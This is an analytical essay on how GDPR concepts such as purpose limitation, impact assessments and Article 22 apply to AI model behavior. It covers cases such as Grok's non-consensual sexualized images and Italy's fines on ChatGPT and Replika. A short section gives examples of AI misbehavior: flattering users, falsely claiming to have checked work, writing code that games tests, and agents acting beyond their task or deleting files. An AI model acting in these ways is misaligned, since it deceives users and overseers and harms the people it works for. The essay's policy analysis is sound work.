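# Where data protection concepts misfit the risks of model behavior

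## Data protection tools and the risks of what models do

Data protection law regulates what organizations do with information about people. The main example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018; the United Kingdom has its own version. Regulators now apply this law to artificial intelligence, and many companies manage AI with the forms and staff they first put in place to comply with it. How well this works depends on the risk. Some AI risks concern information, such as a model storing or leaking people's details. Others concern what the model does, such as giving a user dangerous instructions or deleting files nobody asked it to touch, and these can arise even when an organization handles people's information perfectly.

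### How the GDPR works

The GDPR imposes duties only when someone processes personal data, but it defines both terms broadly. The official text, which UODO, Poland's data protection authority, keeps online, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". This includes names, as well as phone locations and online identifiers that can lead back to someone. Processing includes collecting, storing, consulting, disclosing and erasing data, which in practice covers nearly everything a computer can do with a record. The regulation does not cover data about the dead or private household activity, such as keeping an address book at home.

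Suppose a pizza shop keeps a list of its customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and past orders. Each customer is a data subject, a person the data is about. The shop is the controller, because it decides why the list exists and how to use it. Another firm that hosts the list for the shop is a processor and works to the shop's instructions. The controller has most of the duties. Data subjects have the right to ask to see their data, to ask for it to be corrected or erased, and to object to its use. They also have some protection against important decisions that a machine makes alone.

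Each member state has at least one data protection authority to enforce these rules, such as Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) or Italy's Garante. Britain's is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). An authority can investigate a company, order it to change or stop its processing, and fine it. Wolff, Lehr and Yoo (2024), in *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking*, put the maximum fine at 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is larger. They counted more than 4 billion euros in fines by June 2023, 86% of it against Meta, Google and Amazon. The law also applies to companies outside Europe that offer goods or services to people in the EU, including American AI developers.

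*The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025; first published in 2019) traces the ideas behind the GDPR to the "fair information practices" of the 1970s. The United States applied these practices mainly to its own government and to credit reporting, while Europe extended them to most of the public and private sectors, notably through a 1995 directive. The article describes the GDPR as a data governance framework. The regulation pushes companies to plan how they will collect, use and destroy data, and to bind their suppliers by contract so that the protections still apply when they handle the data. The activities that a company must plan, record and justify are all uses of data.

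### The tools

Article 5 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR, sets out the principles for processing personal data. It first requires processing to be lawful, fair and transparent. Other principles cover accuracy, storage time, security and the controller's duty to show that it complies. The two principles that cause the most trouble for AI are purpose limitation and data minimization.

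Purpose limitation requires an organization to collect personal data for stated purposes and not to use it in ways incompatible with them. A pizza shop that collects addresses to deliver pizza would break this rule if it sold them to a health insurer that wanted to know who orders often.

Data minimization means processing no more personal data than the purpose requires. The shop needs an address and perhaps a phone number, but not a date of birth.

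Article 6 requires a legal basis for any processing and lists six: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the controller's "legitimate interests" where the person's interests do not override them. The shop can rely on the contract to use an address for a delivery, so it does not need consent for that. It would probably ask for consent before sending birthday offers by text message. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Under Article 7, the controller must also be able to prove consent, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Hoofnagle and colleagues compare the standard to consent to medical treatment and point out that the Article 5 principles still bind the controller after someone has agreed.

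Notice is the other half of "notice and consent". When the shop takes customers' details, Article 13 requires it to tell them who it is, what it will do with the details and what rights they have. Article 14 requires much the same explanation to people whose data comes from elsewhere, such as local households on a list the shop bought from a leafleting firm.

Article 25 requires data protection by design and by default, which means the controller must build the data protection principles into its systems and make the protective setting the default. A pizza shop's delivery app, for example, might show a driver only the current address and hide it after delivery.

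Article 35 requires a *data protection impact assessment* (DPIA), a written analysis that the controller completes before starting processing likely to put people's "rights and freedoms" at high risk. A plan to track customers' phones around town and predict when they are hungry would very likely require one, while a paper list of regular customers would not. High risk to rights and freedoms in general triggers the requirement, but the assessment itself covers the effect of the planned operations on "the protection of personal data", a mismatch that matters for AI.

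### What models do

Model behavior is what an AI model says or does when it runs, as distinct from its training data or the data it stores. A chatbot's behavior is mostly text, but the behavior of an AI agent includes actions, which it plans and takes through tools such as email or a code editor with little human involvement in each step. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) explains the difference with a loan application. One system computes a credit score, while another declines the application and writes the refusal to the file. Both may read the same data, and a rule about who may access that data applies equally to both.

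Developers test for many kinds of bad behavior, including alignment failures, where a model pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. Flattery is a common form. A chatbot might praise a user's weak business plan because, in training, people gave higher ratings to answers that pleased them. Deception is more serious. A model might report that it checked every figure in a spreadsheet when it checked none. A model can also game a test. If a programmer asks for code that passes a set of tests, the model might write code that recognizes those tests and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. And an agent can act outside its task, for example by emailing a customer and promising a refund when it was asked only to sort a shop's inbox.

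Only the last of these examples need involve personal data, and even there the customer's email address is not what went wrong.

### How privacy tools reached AI

Data protection authorities acted first, largely because they already had a law to use. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the GDPR had been in force for over four years, while the EU's AI Act was still a draft. Early in 2023, Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members of the European Parliament steering the Act, did not expect it to deal with generative AI in any depth. Wolff and colleagues recount that the Italian authority temporarily banned ChatGPT on March 31, 2023, over four possible GDPR violations. Authorities in France, Spain, Ireland and Germany took preliminary steps, and a European task force followed. OpenAI made changes and the service returned on April 28, though the changes did not appear to settle every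 concern.

Darapaneni and colleagues call the Italian order the first application of purpose-limitation rules to a generative service. That seems a loose reading. The Garante objected that OpenAI gave people no proper notice, that it had no legal basis for training on their data, that ChatGPT produced false information about people, and that nothing kept children from seeing unsuitable answers. The last two complaints concern what the model produced, so regulators were dealing with model behavior from the start, even if the law obliged them to describe it in terms of data.

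Many companies also extended their privacy work to AI. The *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), cites an earlier survey in which more than half of those designing an approach to AI governance were building on a privacy program. Over 40% used existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk. By 2024, 69% of the chief privacy officers IAPP surveyed had taken on responsibility for AI governance.

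*AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) draws on a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories. The privacy team had main responsibility for AI governance at 22% of organizations, legal and compliance at another 22%, IT at 17%, and security at only 5%. Staff usually adapted by adding questions about AI to their existing privacy documents. Respondents were more likely to feel confident of complying with the AI Act where the privacy team was in charge, at 67%. That figure measures confidence in legal compliance, so it provides little evidence about whether their AI behaved better. The IAPP drew on its own professional community, which probably inflates the share of privacy teams.

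The profession has since become more doubtful that privacy is a broad enough frame. In *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025*, based on a survey of more than 600 people between April and June 2025, Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde (2025) write that viewing digital governance within a privacy silo is no longer sufficient. Yet organizations continue to invest in privacy programs. In a 2026 survey by Cisco, which sells products in this market, 90% named AI as the main reason for expanding theirs, according to ITPro's *AI is "forcing a fundamental shift" in data privacy and governance*.

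Legislators have also borrowed from data protection law. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some users of high-risk AI systems, including public bodies, to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. This assessment is similar in form to a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), and under the Act it complements any DPIA the organization has already done.

The two laws otherwise differ in what they regulate. Wolff and colleagues compared them while the AI Act was still unfinished, so their article is partly out of date, but its central distinction is still useful. The GDPR regulates data as an input, by giving individuals rights over each use of their data. The draft AI Act focused on outputs, by placing duties on the owners and operators of AI systems according to how risky their uses were. A general-purpose model, which can perform a wide range of tasks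 its developer never listed, fits neither approach well. Because its uses are open-ended, its risks are hard to assess, and its training data is hard to limit to a specific purpose or to the minimum needed.

The article goes further and doubts that developers can find any workable legal basis for training on scraped personal data. European regulators did not fully agree. In December 2024 their joint board accepted that developers can rely on legitimate interests, subject to conditions. The article also predicts that regulators may come to prefer enforcing the GDPR, because they need only show that a developer trained a model on personal data without an adequate legal basis, whereas a failure to mitigate risk is much harder to prove. But such a case depends on the training data rather than the model's behavior, so an authority could win it even if the chatbot is harmless, and would have no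 such case against the developer of a dangerous chatbot who had an adequate legal basis.

### The trigger question and the effect question

Two questions apply to each data protection tool. The trigger question is whether the behavior meets the legal condition for the tool to apply. The effect question is whether the behavior becomes less likely or less harmful if the tool applies and the organization complies.

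Suppose a hardware store sets up a chatbot at a kiosk, with no login, no camera and no stored conversations. A customer asks how to clean a stained bathroom floor, and the chatbot recommends mixing bleach with an ammonia cleaner, which gives off toxic gas. The GDPR doesn't apply to this exchange because it involves no personal data. The law did apply when the developer trained the model on text from the web, which almost certainly included personal data. But even a perfect legal basis for that training would not have changed the advice about bleach.

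If the store moves the same chatbot into its app, where customers have accounts, the question about the floor is stored with a customer's name. That makes it personal data, so the answer to the trigger question is yes. The store writes a clear notice, states that its purpose is to answer customers' questions, and deletes conversations after thirty days. The next customer with a stained floor still receives the same advice. The answer to the effect question is therefore no for most of the tools, even though the store has complied with them. The DPIA is less clear-cut, because a careful assessor might ask what happens when the answers are wrong.

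When a store's chatbot reveals one customer's address to another customer, personal data is involved. If the store gives the model access to fewer addresses, the model has fewer to reveal.

The two kinds of failure call for different remedies. If a tool would help but its legal condition is not met, legislators can widen the condition. If the tool applies but changes nothing, widening the condition only produces more paperwork about the same behavior. Much of the disagreement over data protection and AI is about which kind of failure is more common, and there are three views. The first is that data protection law already governs most of the behavior that matters, because deployed models handle personal data nearly all the time; IAPP published an analysis on November 30, 2026 headlined "Why privacy law, not AI law, will govern AI agents". The second is that the concepts should be kept but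 redirected, so that purposes, minimums and impact assessments apply to models and what they may do. The third is that behavior is a separate hazard that needs its own rules, like the testing and incident-reporting duties that the AI Act places on the developers of the most powerful models.

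## The view that data protection law already governs model behavior

Many regulators and privacy campaigners think data protection law already covers most of what AI models do to people. When a model edits someone's photo, writes about them or scores their loan application, it processes their personal data, and the GDPR requires that processing to be lawful and fair. They therefore see continuing harm mainly as a reason to enforce the law better.

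*Collateral Damage*, a May 2026 article by the campaign group Privacy International, uses sexualized images produced by the chatbot Grok to argue that data protection law already applies to model behavior. It argues that the scandal "changed how regulators framed the problem", with European authorities treating the images as potentially unlawful processing of personal data as well as offensive content. Britain's ICO takes a similar view of AI agents. Its official Richard Nevinson said in October 2026 that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

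### What the text covers

Article 5 of the GDPR requires organizations to process personal data fairly, but the regulation does not define "fair". The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, explains in its guidelines on data protection by design that processing should not be unjustifiably harmful, discriminatory, unexpected or misleading to the person concerned. This standard covers how people are treated, so it can apply to a model's behavior. Suppose a bank's chatbot uses a customer's account history to talk him into a loan he cannot afford. A regulator could find the processing unfair even if the bank stored that history securely and described it accurately in a privacy notice.

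Article 25 of the GDPR, on data protection by design, applies before anything has gone wrong. It requires controllers to weigh the risks to people's rights and freedoms when they choose safeguards. The preamble lists discrimination, financial loss and damage to reputation among these risks, and a company can cause all three without leaking any records. A developer that releases an image editor without considering how users might abuse other people's photos therefore risks breaching Article 25.

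However, the safeguards in Article 25 must serve the data protection principles and protect the people whose data the controller processes. The article therefore gives a regulator no power over the hardware store's kiosk chatbot and its advice about bleach.

Article 22 of the GDPR comes closest to a rule about machine conduct. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result.

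### Credit scores as decisions

The EU's Court of Justice has read Article 22 broadly. Its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 concerned a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had turned down someone with a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and that the lenders made the decisions.

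The court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to offer a contract. Otherwise applicants would be left without an explanation, because the duty to give one would fall on the lender, and only the agency could do so.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated check found her credit too weak. The court held that the company had to explain, in terms she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Sending her the formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. If the company claimed that the explanation contained trade secrets, it had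 to show them to the authority or a court, which would weigh both sides' interests.

Both judgments support the view that the GDPR governs behavior, because the court looked at what the system did to someone. The same reasoning would cover a language model that ranks job applicants, if the employer simply interviews the top five. But neither judgment required anyone to score people differently. A rejected applicant can find out why the system rejected her and contest the result, while the next applicant faces the same system. Much bad model behavior also involves no decision about a person. A chatbot that praises a weak business plan or falsely reports checking a spreadsheet has not made a decision in the sense of Article 22.

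### The Grok images

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is also available on his social network X. At the end of December 2025, Musk announced that X users could use Grok to edit images posted there. Users soon began using it to undress people in ordinary photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

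According to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), the companies then restricted image generation to paying users around January 9, and on January 14 X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from putting real people in revealing clothing. Two days later *The Guardian* reported that it could still turn photos of fully clothed women into videos of them stripping down to bikinis and post the results on X.

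Data protection authorities responded quickly. Italy's Garante warned in January that such images could seriously violate the GDPR and might be criminal. It had already said, in a December 2025 measure quoted by Privacy International, that anyone who makes a deepfake needs a legal basis under Article 6 and must also meet one of the stricter conditions that Article 9 sets for sensitive data.

On February 3 the ICO (2026) announced formal investigations into xAI and X's European company, X Internet Unlimited Company (XIUC). It wanted to know whether they had processed personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and had built in suitable safeguards. In *X marks the spot*, the law firm Macfarlanes called the ICO's investigation "arguably the more straightforward regulatory path" compared with the parallel one by Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator.

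Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) announced a "large-scale inquiry" into XIUC on February 17. The commission is examining whether the company followed the data protection principles (Article 5), had a legal basis (Article 6), built data protection into the feature (Article 25) and carried out an impact assessment (Article 35). Articles 25 and 35 matter most for model behavior because they concern what X should have considered and prevented before releasing the feature.

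By early December 2026, some ten months later, neither the ICO nor the Irish commission had announced an outcome.

A Dutch court moved faster than regulators. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* that Offlimits, a Dutch organization that fights online sexual abuse, sued xAI and two X companies in February after concluding that regulators were too slow. The companies' lawyers wrote on March 6 that they categorically rejected any suggestion that Grok could still make intimate images of real people without consent. On March 9 Offlimits gave Grok a photo of a real man, and Grok did not check whether he had consented before producing a video of him undressing.

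The Amsterdam judge ruled on March 26 that undressing people in images without their consent breaches the GDPR. The companies had argued that the user creates the image and Grok is only a tool. The judge replied that xAI controls what Grok can do, so it is the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is liable for them. She banned xAI from generating such images of people living in the Netherlands, and banned the X companies from offering Grok on the platform while it breaks that rule. Each company faces a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. Jahangir calls the order the first binding injunction by a European court against an AI image generator over such content.

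The best evidence for this view is a case in which a court applied data protection law to a model's output and ordered the developer to change what the model does. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, explains that the companies lost because they could not show that their safeguards worked. That test concerns the model's behavior, so a better privacy notice would not have helped them pass it.

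The ruling is a fairly weak precedent, though. It is an interim decision, its GDPR reasoning is only a few sentences long, and it does not identify the article that the images breached. The companies did not dispute that making the video involved processing the man's personal data. The court relied on the companies' own privacy policies to treat them as controllers, so a developer with a more cautious policy could contest that status more strongly. The Amsterdam judgment does not cite *Russmedia*, a December 2025 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that online platforms share responsibility as controllers for sensitive personal data in users' posts, although Jahangir links the two rulings.

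The case also shows a limit of the GDPR. Offlimits wanted a ban on child sexual abuse images too, and the judge pointed out that these need not involve personal data, because the child may not exist. That part of the case therefore relied on Dutch tort law. If two users typed the same request into the same chatbot, one with a photo of a real child and one without, data protection law would clearly cover only the first, though the judge banned both kinds of image.

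A British case may go further. After Jess Asato, a Labour member of Parliament, publicly criticized Musk and Grok, users prompted Grok to make sexualized images of her. She says one video showed her being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault. She sued in June 2026 for misuse of private information and breach of UK data protection law. In July, she asked for an order requiring "effective and permanent technical measures" against manipulated images of her (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Her lawyers argue that the way xAI built and trained Grok made the images possible. An order protecting only Asato would be awkward to carry out, because xAI would have to recognize her face in users' uploads or block such edits for everyone.

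### The ban on nudification tools

While these cases continued, the EU banned the tools directly. The ban took effect on December 2, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Under the terms lawmakers agreed in May, nobody may put an AI system on the EU market to create sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). The ban also covers systems that lack reasonable safety measures against such uses, so a general-purpose image generator can break the rule even if its developer never intended it to be used this way. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection among suitable measures.

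If the GDPR already prohibited these images, one possible reason for the ban is that the GDPR had not done so clearly enough. Euronews (2026) reported that EU law had so far dealt with deepfakes only indirectly, as violations of privacy and transparency. Michael McNamara, one of the members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who steered the change, told Euronews that "there was perceived to be a lacuna in the law". IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps* reports that more than 50 MEPs had asked the Commission whether the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, already banned such apps. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission's original proposal for amending the AI Act did not change the list of prohibited practices, and that political groups in Parliament and several governments pushed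 to extend the list.

Britain also directly banned creating such images or asking someone to create them. The ban took effect on February 6, 2026, three days after the ICO opened its investigations, according to SCL's *ICO announces investigation into Grok* (2026).

The other answer is that the law was adequate and the authorities were slow to use it. McNamara spoke only of a perceived gap, and the Amsterdam court had found a GDPR breach before lawmakers struck their deal. The Garante had already used the GDPR against the nudification app Clothoff in October 2025, when it ordered the app's operator to stop processing Italians' data. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, doubts that adding provisions is better than vigorously enforcing the existing ones. Her subject is the Digital Services Act, and X never mentioned Grok in the three annual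 risk reports it filed under that act, but data protection lawyers could make the same complaint about the GDPR.

The ban's first day gave her some support. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU, according to research commissioned by Green MEPs and reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, governed by Estonian law, seemed to have gone. Together the ten sites had drawn over 38 million visits worldwide in October. A single day is too short to judge a law, but the delay was predictable. In June, one national regulator had told Tech Policy Press that the EU had not yet fully settled how enforcement would work (*EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*).

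Both answers are partly right. The GDPR already applied to sexualized images of real people, at least where a company ran the model and handled the photos itself. But the ban covers cases that the GDPR misses or handles badly, such as abuse images of invented children and the sale of nudification programs that run entirely on the buyer's own computer. The seller of such a program never handles the victims' photos and so is hard to call a controller, while the buyer might claim the GDPR's exemption for household activity. The ban also carries a higher maximum fine than the GDPR, at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

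Lawmakers nevertheless borrowed from data protection law when they wrote the ban. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the person shown must have given explicit consent, subject to the same four conditions as consent under the GDPR. Here those conditions determine whether a system may produce a certain kind of image, regardless of who the controller is or what legal basis it claims.

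### Italy's fines for ChatGPT and Replika

Grok's images were unusual because the harmful output was itself a use of someone's personal data. Italy's two best-known chatbot decisions concern more ordinary conversation. In both, the breaches the regulator found mostly did not cover the behavior that worried it.

The Garante's 2023 ban on ChatGPT led to a €15 million fine for OpenAI, announced in December 2024. The Garante upheld its original complaints about legal basis and notice, and also found that OpenAI had not reported a March 2023 data breach to it. OpenAI had no system for checking users' ages, which exposed children under 13 to unsuitable answers. The Garante ordered the company to run a six-month campaign in the Italian media explaining how ChatGPT uses data. The breaches it announced did not include the false statements it had complained about.

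Replika, made by the American company Luka, is a companion chatbot that users can treat as a friend or romantic partner. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data. It was worried about the chatbot's effect on children and emotionally fragile people, and about sexual replies unsuitable for minors. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for having no valid legal basis, an inadequate privacy notice and no effective age check.

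Of these breaches, only the missing age checks have much to do with what the chatbots said. Luka could fix its legal basis and rewrite its privacy notice without changing Replika's replies. A working age check would keep many children away from the sexual replies, but it would not help a lonely adult who grows dependent on the chatbot, although the Garante had named emotionally fragile people as a concern from the start.

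OpenAI appealed the larger fine, and a court in Rome suspended it in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

### What supervisors examine

Formal cases are a small part of a regulator's work. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), released in September by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, covers the commission's supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. This supervision is voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. Companies show the regulator a product before launch, and the regulator tries to get problems fixed while the design can still change. The commission says it dealt with about 180 AI products and services this way, from companies including Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and X.

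Transparency was the most common issue, arising in 72% of the supervisors' decisions, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*. "Decisions" is probably too strong, because the review's own charts count data protection issues in "recommendations". Some companies had reasons for saying little. For example, if a bank explains exactly how its fraud detector works, fraudsters can learn to avoid it. The commission answered that companies must inform people before processing starts, and that no later explanation makes up for failing to do so.

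The review's table of contents roughly shows where the effort went. In the chapter on AI technologies, legal basis takes up about seven pages and transparency about four, with shorter parts on the right to object, data minimization and children. Automated decision-making gets about one page. No heading refers to testing what a model says or does. The supervisors read thousands of pages of documents, including risk assessments, and some of those surely discussed harmful outputs. But the improvements the commission lists are in lawful basis, transparency, data minimization and the protection of children, and only the last is likely to involve much attention to a model's answers.

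Other recent work by regulators follows the same pattern. Ten AI developers satisfied the ICO in October 2026 by changing their data practices. The Data Protection Commission's December statement, *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), is mainly about which data companies may use for training.

Articles 5 and 25 of the GDPR are worded broadly enough to cover many harmful outputs, but regulators spend most of their time on notices and legal bases, which is a problem for the view that data protection law already governs model behavior. Regulators know how to judge a privacy notice, but to judge whether a chatbot manipulates its users, they would have to run it thousands of times and decide what counts as manipulation. The Irish review also describes products as they are before launch, and Grok's image editing became a scandal only once millions of people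 could use it.

### Limits on an agent's memory

In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published guidance on AI agents, with particular attention to their memory. An agent's memory is the information it keeps for later use, which may include notes on a task, records of past conversations and a profile of the user's preferences. The GDPR has no provisions specifically on agent memory, but much of what an agent stores is personal data, so the AEPD applies the usual rules on purpose, minimization and storage time. Under the guidance, an organization should decide what its agent may store and for how long, keep the memories of separate activities apart, and be able to delete them.

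These limits can change what an agent does. Suppose an employee asks an office agent to move a meeting because she has a chemotherapy appointment. A month later, her manager asks the same agent to suggest people for promotion. If the agent keeps one memory for everything, her illness can influence the list, perhaps without anyone noticing. If the company separates scheduling from personnel matters, or deletes the note after the appointment, the agent has no information about her illness when it suggests names. Following an ordinary reading of the GDPR therefore makes this kind of bad behavior less likely, even if the company doesn't foresee exactly how the agent would misuse the information.

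Memory limits do much less to prevent mistakes within a single task. An agent told to free up space on a shared drive can delete the payroll folder without remembering anything about anyone. Carelessly wiping the agent's memory could even make this more likely, if the company does it every week and erases last week's instruction never to touch that folder. The GDPR gives the company no reason to delete the instruction, which contains no personal data, but the company can keep it only if it has stored it separately from the notes about people.

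## The view that the concepts should be extended from data to models

Some scholars think data protection law has the right concepts but applies them to the wrong thing. The GDPR limits what a hospital may do with its patients' records. It does much less to limit what happens to a model trained on those records, even though anyone who obtains the model can use it on people who were never patients there. These scholars would apply concepts such as purpose limitation and prior assessment to the model itself, or to the inferences it produces and transmits about people.

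### Purpose limitation for models

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier have worked out a proposal of this kind in detail. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, they imagine researchers at a university hospital who want to detect depression from the sound of a person's voice. Psychiatric patients volunteer recordings and medical records, and the researchers remove everything that could identify the patients. The resulting model could help doctors diagnose depression, but it could also help an employer turn down applicants who sound depressed in a job interview. That second use already has a market. *AI models*, heise online's interview with the two scholars, mentions a company whose software is meant to recognize depressed applicants by their voices.

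The proposal divides the development and use of a model into three stages. First, a developer collects data and trains the model, and the GDPR applies if the data is personal. Next, someone stores, copies, sells or publishes the trained model, which is a large set of numbers. If nobody can trace those numbers back to individual patients, they are anonymous data, which the GDPR does not cover. Finally, someone runs the model on a particular person, and the GDPR applies again because the result is about that person.

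The gap is in the middle stage. The hospital told its patients that their recordings would serve psychiatric research, but that promise covers only personal data. The hospital can therefore sell an anonymous model to a recruitment firm without breaching the GDPR. Whether a model is anonymous depends on how the developer trained it, and lawyers disagree about whether large language models are. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier think the danger is the same either way, since an anonymous detector works just as well on job applicants.

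They don't think the problem is solved when the GDPR applies again at the final stage. An applicant can refuse to let the firm analyze her voice, but she will probably lose her chance at the job. The firm can also build the detector into a larger model that produces only "invite" or "do not invite". No depression score would then appear anywhere, so she would struggle to prove that one had influenced the result. The patients can't help her either, because they can't track the model from buyer to buyer. Ruschemeier told heise online that a patient who agrees to such research is in effect deciding for everyone the model might later assess.

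Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose two rules:

- A developer may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected.
- Anyone who trains a model on an existing dataset, even an anonymous one, must be able to prove what it was originally collected for and must keep to that purpose.

Without the second rule, the hospital could give the recruitment firm the anonymized recordings to train its own detector. The two scholars cite a 2023 newspaper report that UK Biobank, a large store of volunteers' health data, had shared anonymized datasets with insurance companies.

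The AI Act already classifies recruitment software as high-risk, whatever the software was first built for, so European applicants have some protection without the new rules. The scholars reply that the act regulates the final use but not the sale of the model. This reply is convincing mainly because hidden reuse is hard to detect. If an authority could always tell what was inside a recruitment tool, a ban on using it would mostly be enough.

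### Stating the purpose and checking it

Under the proposal, a developer would state the model's purpose before training and check that the data fits it. The developer would also assess how else people could use the model, including in unintended ways. For the depression detector, these other uses would certainly include insurance and hiring. If any likely use is high-risk, the developer would have to register the model in a public database, and the registered purpose would bind anyone who later obtained the model.

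Such limits are hard to enforce once anyone can download the model, so a developer would need the authority's permission before publishing a high-risk model. The authority could instead require "hosted access", where the model stays on the developer's servers and users send it queries. The hospital could then refuse access to a recruitment firm. If the firm had its own copy, screening applicants with it would still break the rule, but the authority might never find out.

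The next step is to decide whether a new use is close enough to the old one, and Article 6(4) of the GDPR has a compatibility test for this. The controller considers the link between the two purposes, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for people and any safeguards. Moving the detector from one psychiatric clinic to another would presumably pass, and moving it to a recruitment firm should fail. Putting it in a phone app that screens users for depression and then sells them therapy is harder to judge, because the purpose is still more or less medical and the company would have every reason to call it compatible.

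Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier do not want to copy this test. They object that its criteria are too vague, that the controller applies them to itself, and that the controller can skip the test by obtaining consent. In their German article, *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle* (2024), they add that a company that buys a dataset usually counts as a new controller and can start again with its own legal basis. They prefer the method of the European Health Data Space, an EU law on sharing health records, which lists permitted and prohibited purposes. The permitted purposes include public health monitoring, and the prohibited ones include advertising to people and excluding them from insurance.

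They leave open whether a new purpose must match the original or only be compatible with it. The first of their two rules suggests that it must match, but elsewhere they write of compatibility, which would give the therapy app a much better chance.

A list of approved purposes would also fix a weakness in the two rules. A firm could pay volunteers to record their voices and tell them plainly that it is building a tool to screen job applicants for depression. The data and the model would have the same purpose, so both rules would be satisfied, but the applicants would be no better off. For this reason the German article also requires the purpose to be legitimate, and it leaves that decision to a democratically accountable body instead of the company or the people whose data is used.

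Under the original proposal, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, would check that developers register their models and that later uses fit the registered purposes. The German article is less definite about enforcement and also considers a new authority or separate rules for each sector. In a June 2025 talk, *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2025) were still exploring how to build the scheme into the AI Act's existing database. The scheme remains an academic proposal, and no authority yet has these powers.

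### General-purpose models

Unlike a depression detector, a chatbot that writes poems, code and legal letters has no obvious purpose. The German article argues that general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", the AI Act's category for the most powerful ones, should also have to keep to stated purposes, and that this would rule out models with open-ended purposes. Lawmakers would draw up a list of acceptable purposes, users and settings through a democratic process.

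Taken literally, this rule would end the leading chatbots in their present form, since their developers sell them for almost any use. The practical effect would depend on the wording of the list, which the two scholars have left for separate work. They acknowledge that people can describe a purpose at many levels of detail. If the list included "office work", most current uses could probably continue. If it included only "drafting letters for tax advisers", developers would have to build or lock down a separate product for each entry.

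A further difficulty is that the first rule would seem to prohibit nearly every large language model. Developers take much of their training data from the open web, where almost no one posted recipes, complaints or holiday photos to help train a chatbot. Ruschemeier accepts much of this consequence. She told heise online that the big technology companies should train only on data whose origin they can prove, though she was "not particularly hopeful" that they would.

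Researchers sometimes object that nobody can know what a large dataset is good for until they have explored it. The German article replies that basic research can be a valid purpose. A team could explore freely, but would need a new review before putting the resulting model to practical use. This works well for a university laboratory, but less well for a company that releases a general-purpose model and learns from its customers how they want to use it.

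Some companies have already tried to define purposes to their own advantage. The AI Act assigns many duties based on a system's "intended purpose", as described by its provider. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, reports that some providers of general-purpose systems were trying to reduce their exposure by excluding high-risk uses in their terms. Adding such an exclusion takes little effort and doesn't make the model any less able to perform a high-risk task such as ranking job applicants.

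### A right to reasonable inferences

A second proposal starts from inferences, the conclusions a company draws about a person from data, such as a guess that a customer is pregnant based on her purchases. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Wachter and Mittelstadt called inferences "economy class" personal data because people have weaker rights to see, correct or delete them than they have over the details they supply themselves. They partly blamed the EU's Court of Justice. Its judgments until then had mostly applied data protection law to what went into a system, so people who objected to the resulting assessment had to rely on other laws.

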